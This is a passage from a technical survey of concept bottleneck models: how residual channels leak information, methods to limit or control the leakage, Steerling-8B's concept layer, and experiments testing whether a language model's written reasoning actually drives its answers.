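| CUB | Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| CUB | Iterative normalisation | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| CUB | Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee x-rays | Plain channel | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
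| Knee x-rays | Covariance penalty | 72% | 82% | 56% | 57% |
| Knee x-rays | Iterative normalisation | 71% | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| Knee x-rays | Mutual information penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

On CIFAR-100, only the mutual information penalty made much difference. Giving the model another image's group lowered accuracy to 8%, close to the 5% limit for a channel that identifies only the kind of object within its group. With arbitrary values in the channel, accuracy was 11%, the same as for a CBM without a channel. The penalty brought the model close to the intended split between concepts and channel without reducing its accuracy.

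The CUB results show why one kind of test isn't enough. Iterative normalisation and the mutual information penalty both gave 96% accuracy with true concepts. With another bird's concepts, the model using iterative normalisation was still right 60% of the time, while the model using the mutual information penalty was right only 19% of the time.

Separation could also lower accuracy. On the x-rays, the mutual information penalty reduced it to 67%, below the 69% of a CBM with no channel. On CUB with the noisy per-image labels, the penalty reduced accuracy from 76% to 73%, and supplying the true labels raised it only to 75%. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the other models had learned to ignore these concepts, and that separation merely forced the head to use them.

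They also checked whether a measure of dependence could replace the tests. On CIFAR-100 with 8 to 32 residual units, estimated mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy after correction, while correlation accounted for at most 13%. But on CUB, correlation was the better predictor at five of the seven channel sizes.

Independence is also a questionable target when the missing fact is correlated with a concept. Suppose 90% of black-winged birds have hooked bills and 90% of pale-winged birds have straight ones. A channel that records bill shape then shares information with the wing concept and is penalised. The channel can avoid the penalty by recording whether the bill is the usual one for the bird's wing colour. But the head then needs the wing score to work out the bill shape, so a wrong wing score can also lead to the wrong bill shape.

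### Switching off the channel during training

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* switches off the whole channel for randomly chosen training examples, rather than changing the channel's contents, so that the head has to learn to predict from the concepts too. One test used small pictures of ten types of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts such as "tops". The true concepts alone allow at most 60% accuracy. The model reached 57.1% without a channel and 92.4% with one.

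The paper measures how much a model depends on its concepts by calculating their share of its predictive ability. It averages how much the concepts improve prediction on their own and how much they improve it when added to the channel. It does the same for the channel, then divides the concepts' average by the sum of the two averages. The paper measures improvement as the reduction in loss, but accuracy makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose guessing gives 10% accuracy, the concepts alone give 60%, and the concepts and channel together give 92%.

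| Channel contents | Accuracy with channel alone | Value of concepts | Value of channel | Concepts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label itself | 90% | (50 + 2)/2 = 26 | (80 + 32)/2 = 56 | 0.32 |
| Mostly what the concepts lack | 20% | (50 + 72)/2 = 61 | (10 + 32)/2 = 21 | 0.74 |

Switching off the channel more often raised the concepts' share, and models with a higher share gained more from corrections. With incomplete concepts, accuracy stayed close to that of an unrestricted network even when the channel was almost always off during training. The channel can still matter when the concepts' share is high, and in the clothing test it supplied 35 points of accuracy. In Debot and Marra's tests, a similar method reduced dependence on the channel less than their independence penalty did.

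### The case for benign leakage

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid CBM with concept scores $\hat C$ and channel $Z$, these are:

**Sufficiency** means that the channel holds everything the input says about the label beyond the concepts:

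$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

**Localisation** means that whatever concept $i$ adds to the other concepts is available from its own score and not already in the channel:

$$I(Y; \hat C_i \mid Z, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $C_{-i}$ stands for all the concepts except $i$.

In the four-species example with wing colour as the only concept, both right-hand sides equal 1 bit. The table shows the left-hand sides for a perfect wing score and three possible channels.

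| Channel contents | Sufficiency: $I(Y;Z \mid C)$ | Localisation: $I(Y;\hat C \mid Z)$ | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| Bill shape | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| Bill shape and wing colour | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |

The general definition splits each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes and a part that it doesn't, so it also covers concept embeddings. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the conditions necessary for a model to be both accurate and intervenable, but acknowledges that meeting them doesn't guarantee that the model responds to corrections, because that also depends on the label head.

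To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the joint loss:

$$L_y + \lambda L_c + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}}, \qquad L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\left[L_y\big(f(c, z(x)),\, y\big)\right].$$

The new term is the label loss when the head receives the true value of every concept along with the channel's usual contents. Computing it requires only one more pass through the head, and adding it lengthened training for a concept embedding model by about 10%. RandInt, which corrects random subsets of concepts during training, approximates this term.

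The connection with sufficiency follows from the lowest value that a flexible enough head can reach:

$$H(Y \mid C, Z) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; Z \mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, which depends only on the data, so the model can lower this minimum only by putting more of the missing information into the channel. The proof assumes that a correction replaces the concept's part of the bottleneck with its true value, so it doesn't show that the loss produces localisation.

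For localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, and that using the corrected score is simpler than encoding the concept a second time in the channel. The new loss also adds a more direct incentive. In the earlier calculation with a copied concept, every split of the weights fitted the training data equally well. The new loss favours the concept over its copy whenever the encoder makes a mistake on a training image, because the head then receives the true value alongside a wrong copy. This incentive disappears if the encoder makes no mistakes on the training images.

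He tested the hypothesis on a network trained without any concept loss. He treated 22 of its internal units as concept scores in $L_{\text{int}}$ and found that "correcting" them at test time improved species accuracy. The units had also come to predict the concepts, with a mean AUC of 80.8%. This supports the idea that the loss encourages localisation. It also means that correcting a model's concept scores can improve its predictions even when those scores recognise the concepts much less reliably than an ordinary CBM's do.

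### The test with 500 unlabelled units

The main experiment used the hybrid CBM described earlier, with 22 CUB concepts and 500 unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained CBM, which has little opportunity to leak. The last column gives the average overlap with an independent CBM's five largest weights for a species.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Matches among the top five |
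|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (between two random seeds) |
| Hybrid CBM with the added loss | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without the added loss | – | – | 2.01 |

With the added loss, the hybrid was almost 26 points more accurate than the independent CBM. It recognised concepts about as well and gave its largest weights to nearly the same concepts. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent CBM was with every concept corrected. Concept embedding models trained without RandInt became responsive to corrections too, and Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern on four other datasets.

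The loss helped some designs more than others. On the version of AwA2 with nine concepts, a jointly trained CBM with one probability per concept started out more accurate than an independent CBM. Correcting its concepts then lowered its accuracy, because each correction overwrote leaked information.

These results show that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence that the hybrid makes predictions in the same way as the independent CBM. The head has 500 unlabelled inputs, and many small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones. If five concepts each have a weight of 2 and 500 units each have a weight of 0.1, the concepts can contribute at most 10 to the logit. The unlabelled units can contribute 50 if their values go up to 1, and nothing limits their values to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the comparison for different numbers of top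 weights and found similar agreement, but ranking the weights doesn't measure the combined effect of the small ones.

The accuracy figures also support this. The two models predict the concepts equally well and rank them almost identically, yet one classifies many more birds correctly. Most of that difference presumably comes from the unlabelled units, and the top five weights don't show it.

A model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its channel, as Debot and Marra pointed out. The added loss doesn't discourage use of the channel, and by the sufficiency argument it rewards the model for putting useful information there.

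A user also can't read the part of the reason that lies in the residual channel. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also explains its answers only partly when concepts are missing. But the independent CBM's concepts leave out only facts about the bird that the head didn't use, so anyone with the scores and weights can recompute the prediction. The hybrid's 22 scores aren't enough to do this. The hybrid is the better choice for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions that improve with advice, but someone who has to check that a decision did not depend on a forbidden feature has a good reason to prefer the less accurate independent CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that reliance on misleading features is a legitimate concern but treats it as a general problem of neural networks, outside his argument.

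### Correct concepts that make predictions worse

In an October 2026 paper, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still do much worse after a correction. They prove this by constructing an example, which can be restated using birds.

Let $C$ be 1 for black wings and $U$ be 1 for a hooked bill, with all four combinations equally common. The model predicts a number, $Y = C + 3U$. Its wing score $\hat C$ is wrong for 10% of birds. The channel doesn't record the bill directly. It holds $Z = \hat C \oplus U$, which is 1 when exactly one of the wing score and the bill value is 1. The head recovers the bill by combining the two again:

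$$f(c, z) = c + 3\,(c \oplus z).$$

Suppose a bird has black wings and a straight bill, so $Y = 1$, but the encoder wrongly gives the wings a score of 0.

| | Wing value | Channel | Bill inferred by the head | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | Straight | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | Hooked | 4 | 3 |

Correcting the wing score makes the head compute the wrong bill, because the channel's value indicated the bill only in combination with the old wing score. Averaged over all birds, the squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Localisation holds exactly, but sufficiency falls short by 0.47 bits. If the encoder is wrong for only 1% of birds, the shortfall shrinks to 0.08 bits, but bits don't measure how large the resulting errors are. If the bill also counts for 100 instead of 3, a correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 100.

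The wing score and the channel are statistically independent in this example, so the mutual information penalty would not detect the problem. The loss $L_{\text{int}}$ could in principle fix it. If the channel recorded the bill directly, sufficiency would hold exactly and every corrected prediction would be right. The theorem therefore shows that approximately meeting the conditions guarantees little, but not that the training method must fail.

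A more practical weakness is that $L_{\text{int}}$ trains the head on fully corrected concepts, while real users usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on CUB with 32 unlabelled units and 80 different sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and checked whether the average label loss ever rose above its starting value.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest rise along the way | Orders with a rise | Species accuracy |
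|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% |
| With $L_{\text{int}}$ | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| With $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The additional term $L_{\text{mono}}$ is their remedy. During training, it picks a random set $S$ of corrected concepts and one more concept $i$, and penalises any increase in the label loss $\ell$ from the extra correction:

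$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\left[\max\left(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\; 0\right)\right].$$

This term can change the channel and the head but not the concept scores, so the model can't lower the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

The share of harmful orders makes the harm seem worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues count any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful. A rise of 0.0054 reduces the typical probability of the right species by only about half a percent of its value. These figures are averages over all test birds, so the probability may fall much more for individual birds. Harm was greater when the concept set left out more information about the species. $L_{\text{int}}$ also made the concept scores somewhat less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156. With both $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$, the error was 0.146.

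### Updating the channel after a correction

In the bird example, the correction did harm because the channel kept its old value. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from October 2026, allows a correction to change the channel. Marcou and colleagues build on stochastic CBMs, an earlier design that models correlations between concepts, and extend it to unlabelled units. For each image, the network computes a joint normal distribution over the concept logits $\ell_c$ and the residual logits $\ell_r$:

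$$\begin{pmatrix} \ell_c \\ \ell_r \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal N\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu_c \\ \mu_r \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{cc} & \Sigma_{cr} \\ \Sigma_{rc} & \Sigma_{rr} \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

The model samples logits from this distribution, turns them into probabilities, and uses those to sample a 0 or 1 for each concept and each residual unit. A linear head makes predictions from these zeros and ones, and during training the model averages the head's predictions over 100 samples.

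When a user corrects a concept, the model sets its logit to a typical high or low value from the training data and works out what the other logits should be, given that value. With one concept and one residual unit, the residual logit's new mean and variance are

$$\mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\left(\ell_c^{*} - \mu_c\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_r^2 - \frac{\sigma_{rc}^2}{\sigma_c^2},$$

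where $\ell_c^{*}$ is the corrected concept logit, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance.

Suppose the logit for "has black wings" has a mean of −1, and an unlabelled unit that tracks hooked bills has a mean of −0.5. Both variances are 1. The user confirms that the wings are black, which sets the wing logit to 2, an increase of 3. The effect on the bill unit depends on the covariance. The last column gives the bill unit's probability at its new mean. Before the correction, this probability was 38%.

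| Covariance | New mean of the bill unit | New variance | Probability of "hooked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| 0.6 | −0.5 + 0.6 · 3 = 1.3 | 0.64 | 79% |
| 0.95 | −0.5 + 0.95 · 3 = 2.35 | 0.10 | 91% |

The last row resembles a unit that copies the wing concept. In a plain hybrid CBM, such a copy would keep the encoder's mistake and counteract the correction, but here the correction changes the copy along with the concept. If the bill were clearly visible, the variance of its logit should be small. Its covariance with the wings would then also have to be small, and the correction would leave it almost unchanged.

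Because the network computes a new covariance for each image, the method could in principle also handle the example by Verghese and colleagues. For a bird with a straight bill, the channel equals the wing score, so the covariance should be positive. It should be negative for a bird with a hooked bill. The correction would then change the channel in the right direction in both cases.

Marcou and colleagues also train with $L_{\text{int}}$, which they compute using the updated channel. Their main experiments used 20 residual units. The table gives label accuracy before any correction.

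| Model | CUB | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2-Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 68.60% | 64.77% | 92.93% | 92.50% |
| Hard CBM | 69.63% | 47.87% | 92.30% | 68.20% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.30% | 49.03% | 91.87% | 68.43% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.50% | 64.77% | 92.63% | 91.87% |
| Residual stochastic CBM without $L_{\text{int}}$ | 70.87% | 64.43% | 92.60% | 91.87% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.80% | 68.20% | 92.77% | 91.77% |

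With only 22 concepts on CUB, the new model is about 20 points more accurate than the hard CBM and 3 points more accurate than the standard network. The stochastic CBM, which models correlations between the concepts, is only about 1 point more accurate than the hard CBM, so the new model's gain comes mainly from the unlabelled units. With a complete concept list, the channel makes little difference.

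Corrections also work well on CUB-Incomplete. With every concept corrected, accuracy is above 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear head that receives only the true concepts. After the first few corrections, the model is also more accurate than a concept embedding model, which matters because experts rarely have time to check every concept. Corrections work less well on AwA2, where the first ones slightly worsen the model's concept estimates overall. With the complete list of concepts, the fully corrected model still predicts labels less accurately than a linear head that receives the true concepts.

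With the added loss $L_{\text{int}}$, the model with 500 residual units responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20. The concept estimates improved similarly with and without the loss, so the difference in response came from how much the head used them.

The 500-unit model without $L_{\text{int}}$ could update its channel after a correction but still didn't respond, so the ability to update wasn't enough by itself. Marcou and colleagues give a possible reason. A concept and a residual unit can vary together from one image to the next through their means, while their covariance for any single image stays close to zero. The unit is then effectively a copy of the concept, but correcting the concept doesn't move it. They show that the covariances differ between two test images, but they don't report how far corrections move the channel or how accurate the model would be if the channel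 stayed fixed. Most of the model's responsiveness might therefore come from $L_{\text{int}}$, which also works in ordinary hybrid CBMs. The joint distribution also requires a large covariance matrix for every image, with 136,503 distinct entries for 22 concepts and 500 residual units.

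## Concept layers and written reasoning in language models

No list of concepts covers everything that can determine the next word, so a language model with a concept layer usually needs a large residual channel. The main example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026. It writes by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64. At each position, 32 layers turn the surrounding text into a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would multiply $h$ by a weight vector $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get that token's logit, $h^\top W_y$. Steerling-8B inserts a concept layer just before this step.

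### How Steerling-8B divides the hidden state

The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how the layer works. Two small networks read $h$ and give every concept a score between 0 and 1. Every concept also has its own vector, which the model learns during training. The layer multiplies each vector by its score and adds up the results. This gives one sum, $\hat k$, for 33,732 supervised concepts, which have names and training labels, and another, $\hat u$, for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have neither. Whatever the two sums miss is the residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$. The output layer receives $\hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$, and because it is linear, every token's logit splits into three parts:

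$$\ell_y = \hat k^\top W_y + \hat u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y .$$

The concept parts split further into one number per concept. For example, if "cooking" has a score of 0.5 and its vector at full strength would add 4 to the logit of "oven", it contributes 2.

This split is exact, but it would be exact for any concepts at all, because the residual makes up the difference:

$$\hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h .$$

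An appendix to the report notes that, in normal use, the output layer receives the same vector it would receive from $h$ directly. If someone replaced all the concept vectors with random ones and recomputed the residual, the predictions would stay the same and the contributions would still add up. The report acknowledges that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Whether the contributions mean anything therefore depends on training.

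The concept labels come from Atlas, an automatic system that labelled more than a trillion tokens. Each label applies to a chunk of text, typically about 150 tokens long, and doesn't show which words express the concept. Besides the usual loss for predicting tokens, training uses three others:

- **The concept loss** compares each label with the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$, where $k_t$ is the concept's score at token $t$. Scores of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere give 0.75.
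- **The reconstruction loss** trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the true supervised concepts leave out, by minimising $\lVert \hat u - (h - \hat k_{\text{true}}) \rVert^2$. The better this works, the smaller the residual becomes.
- **The independence loss** penalises covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, to discourage the discovered concepts from repeating the supervised ones.

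Training also applies dropout to the residual and, to limit leakage, sometimes replaces the predicted supervised concepts with the true ones. The model receives only true values at first, and later receives them half the time. Their share falls to zero during a final phase of 150 billion tokens, which follows the main 1.2 trillion, because true concepts aren't available when the model is in use.

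These measures leave room for leakage. A "cooking" score can satisfy the concept loss by being high at any token in the chunk, so the position of the high score can carry other information. After the final phase, the layer uses only the 32 highest supervised scores at each position, but the choice of 32 concepts out of 33,732 could in principle encode about 364 bits, while picking one of 100,000 tokens takes less than 17 bits. The report acknowledges that a "sports" score might also encode gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would then be correct, but the name would describe only part of what the score encodes.

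The separation between supervised and discovered concepts also weakened during training. The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the main phase, then rose sharply and ended at 1.91. The final phase lowered it only to 1.55. According to the report, heavier masking and greater reliance on predicted concepts caused the rise. Since the loss measures only linear dependence, the two groups may share more information than it captures.

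### How much of each prediction comes from the concepts

The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives the concept layer's share of the contribution to each token as over 84%. The measure is

$$\frac{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y|}{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|},$$

averaged over many predictions. The technical report gives 85.1% after the main phase of training and 87.6% after the final one. Two invented cases show what a high share can hide.

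| Case | Supervised | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 2 | 2 | 91% |
| B | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 10 | 85% |

In case A, the two groups of concepts cancel out, so the logit equals the residual's contribution. In case B, almost all of the logit comes from discovered concepts, so a user who reads only the supervised ones learns little about the prediction.

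A more direct test is to remove the residual and run the model again, as in the bottleneck mode used for the Sidechannel Independence Score. Guide Labs found that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the finished model doesn't depend heavily on it for those tasks. However, the discovered concepts stayed in place during the test.

Leaving the residual out from the start of training had a much larger effect. In an experiment with a model of about 1 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. HellaSwag has four possible continuations for each text, so guessing gives 25%. The model without a residual had a concept share of 100% because it had no other channel.

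One possible reason for the difference is that the designers stop the token-prediction loss from passing back through the discovered concepts' predictions. The residual may therefore help train the earlier layers even if the finished model doesn't need it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that left the residual out of the sum, so every prediction had to go through supervised or discovered concepts.

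### Discovered concepts as a residual channel

The discovered concepts are unlabelled during training, so they can serve as a residual channel even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how they are named afterwards, by multiplying a concept's vector by the output weights and looking for a theme among the tokens it promotes most. Some themes are clear, such as British spelling, forms of "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for supervised ones, though the full ranges overlapped considerably.

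A name chosen this way describes which tokens the concept promotes, not what in the text activates it. If a concept promotes database keywords and the model writes one, the name "database keywords" mostly restates the output. The supervised concepts have names from the start, and their scores predicted held-out labels with an AUC of 96.2%. But as with ordinary CBMs, accurate scores can contain extra information.

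The 101,196 discovered concepts also have at most 256 linearly independent vectors between them, because the model saves memory by computing the vectors as the product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 256. Many different combinations of scores could therefore give the output layer the same $\hat u$. In what they can pass to the output, the discovered concepts are equivalent to a channel of 256 unlabelled numbers.

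A Sidechannel Independence Score for the named concepts would have to fix both $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$, because removing $\varepsilon$ alone tests only part of the channel.

### Why the last layer doesn't explain the earlier ones

The contributions describe the final hidden state, not how the model computed it. Suppose the model completes "The currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands is the" with "yen". The earlier layers might have identified Japan and then its currency, or they might have linked "Mount Fuji" and "currency" directly to "yen". Either computation could produce a final hidden state that the concept layer splits into "Japan" and "money", with identical contributions.

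The concept layer's position also limits the effect of editing a concept score. When the model predicts a later token, its 32 layers read the hidden states they computed for earlier positions, not the concept scores at those positions. Changing a score therefore affects only the prediction at that position, unless it changes the token the model writes there. In an ordinary CBM, the label head can use only the concepts. The technical report similarly limits its claim to specific questions about attribution rather than every part of the network.

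Readers raised related objections on the forum Hacker News, where adebayoj announced the model for the company in the post *Steerling-8B, a language model that can explain any token it generates*. One reader wrote that attribution for individual tokens doesn't explain how the model reasons. Another argued that training scores to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. adebayoj replied that the concepts feed directly into the linear output layer, so anyone can calculate each concept's effect on each logit.

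The reply is correct about the output layer. Changing a concept's score while holding everything else fixed, including the residual, changes the logits by the calculated amount. But the same would be true of randomly chosen vectors, and the calculation doesn't show whether the earlier layers used the concept to reach the prediction.

A third reader imagined a language model that overheats an industrial plant. The operators find that a "temperature" concept contributed to the mistake, reduce its weight, and see in a simulation that the mistake disappears. The reader doubted that the simulation should satisfy a regulator, because the network is highly nonlinear and might behave differently in other situations. Guide Labs' published measurements cover average contributions and benchmark scores, not whether a repair continues to work.

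### What steering tests

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also tests whether users can steer the model towards a concept by adding a multiple of the concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers. A language model then rates how strongly the concept appears in the text and how well the text reads, each from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over 72 concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
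|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after final phase | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it lowered the quality of the text. The final phase included short periods of training on steering, which rewarded the model for activating the added concept and choosing words associated with it.

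These results show that many concept vectors point in useful directions, but they don't show that the model normally uses the concept scores. Because the output layer receives all of $h$, a vector added to $h$ can change the output without changing the concept's score. After the main phase, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength.

### Removing concept information from an unlabelled layer

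In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added two parallel layers to the language model Llama3-8B. One has a unit for each concept, such as the four topics in a collection of news articles, and the other is unlabelled. As in other hybrid CBMs, the output layer could learn to ignore the concept units, so the researchers tried to stop the unlabelled layer from holding information about the concepts.

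To prevent this, they used adversarial training. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, and the layer learns to make the classifier's probabilities equal. The loss for the layer is

$$L_e = \sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the classifier gives to concept $i$. With four topics, a confident prediction of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives a loss of −0.24, while equal probabilities give the minimum of −2.

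To test the result, Sun and colleagues set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens from the model without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Dataset | Chance level | Match without adversarial training | Match with it | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
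|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AG News topics | 25% | 52% | 85% | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia categories | 7% | 21% | 76% | 35.1 | 37.6 |

The adversarial training greatly improved control on all four datasets, though it made the film reviews much less fluent. Without it, control was two to three times the chance level on the last two datasets, although Sun and colleagues describe control without it as close to random. The concept units recognised topics in existing text about equally well with and without adversarial training, so concept accuracy again did not show how much the output depended on the concepts.

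The classifier is linear, so the unlabelled layer can still hold concept information in a nonlinear form. Setting a unit to 100 shows that the unit can control the text, but it doesn't show how much the unit contributes at its usual values. With only 2 to 14 concepts, the unlabelled layer has to supply almost everything else the model writes about.

In the version for classifying text, one training step builds task leakage into the concept labels. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a separate model scores how similar each text is to each concept. Sun and colleagues then set a concept's score to zero for every text outside the class it was listed for. If "overpriced" is listed for negative reviews, its target becomes zero in every positive review, including one that says "overpriced but delicious". The unit therefore learns to respond to a mixture of high prices and a negative opinion.

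This step raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary model's 97.8%. Gains on the other three datasets ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from leakage, since the step uses the label to change the concept targets. People rated how well concepts matched the texts that activated them most, with an average of 4.12 out of 5 compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. But they saw only these top-scoring texts, so they couldn't have spotted reviews that mention high prices but score low on that concept.

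Sun and colleagues also removed the "overpriced" unit from the Yelp model, which changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews did describe something as overpriced. Some of the remaining 21% may be the judging model's mistakes, but we would also expect such cases if the unit carried some general information about negative reviews.

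### Written reasoning is not a bottleneck

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The text looks like a readable intermediate step, but the model can still read the question when it writes the answer. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, the model computes

$$p(a \mid q, r), \quad\text{not}\quad p(a \mid r).$$

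The question therefore acts as a residual channel. If the reasoning contains the right intermediate result, the model may have used it or worked out the answer again from the question. To tell which happened, researchers have to change the reasoning while keeping the question the same.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this with puzzles made of invented words, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. A puzzle might give the facts that the lorp of Zeb is Mip, the tav of Mip is Rol, and the tav of Kun is Sef, then ask for the tav of the lorp of Zeb. The model should write "Mip" as its first step and "Rol" as its second and final one. The actual puzzles took two to six steps, with 50 of each length.

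For each step, they prepared a version of the puzzle with one fact changed. For example, if the lorp of Zeb is Kun instead of Mip, the answer becomes Sef. They ran the model on the changed puzzle, saved its internal activations where it wrote "Kun", and inserted them into the original run where it had written "Mip". The visible text still contained "Mip", so if the model then answered "Sef", its answer depended on its internal activations at that step.

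Checking for a specific predicted answer is stricter than checking whether the answer changes, because damage to the model's computation could also change the answer. For comparison, the researchers edited the written step itself from "Mip" to "Kun", deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often each change led to the predicted answer.

| Change | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
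|---|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Same activations at a random position | 11.3% | – |
| Activations at the fact in the puzzle | 83% | – |

In the larger model, most answers therefore depended on the written steps. Changing the fact in the puzzle, which should affect everything that follows, produced the predicted answer only slightly more often than changing the steps did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that the effect of changing the steps was about 96% as large as the effect of changing the fact, though the figures in the table give 93%. As expected, changes made after the model had written its answer never altered that answer.

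Qwen3-4B followed the changed activations in 75% to 79% of cases at every puzzle length. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 68.4% of cases for two-step puzzles but only 29.7% for six-step puzzles. The analysis included only puzzles that the model had originally solved in the right format, which were 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much answers depend on the reasoning. In the larger model, editing text gave a figure 11.4 points higher than replacing activations did on matching cases, and the gap reached 20.2 points for two-step puzzles. But replacing activations could understate the dependence. They inserted the new activations at the eighth of 36 layers, so information about the original word could still reach later tokens through earlier layers. Editing the text changes the word at every layer. The true dependence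 may therefore lie between the two measurements.

These puzzles may also make models rely more on their written steps, because the models have not already learned the answers and cannot easily produce them in one go. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only two small models from one family, and they caution that results could differ for mathematics or programming.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that some written steps have almost no effect on accuracy. For steps that an earlier test had marked as unnecessary, it replaces the words with the same number of tokens from another problem's reasoning. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, compared with 2.0 points at a neighbouring step and 2.1 points at a random one. The paper concludes that the model ignores the unnecessary steps, although accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers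 change.

Even the replacements at other steps had a small effect, perhaps because the rest of the reasoning stayed in place. If a later line already contains the answer, the model can copy it without using the changed step. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading a finished chain of reasoning rely mainly on such explicit answers, even if they needed the intermediate steps when they wrote the chain. The puzzle experiments avoid this problem because the model regenerates everything after the changed step.
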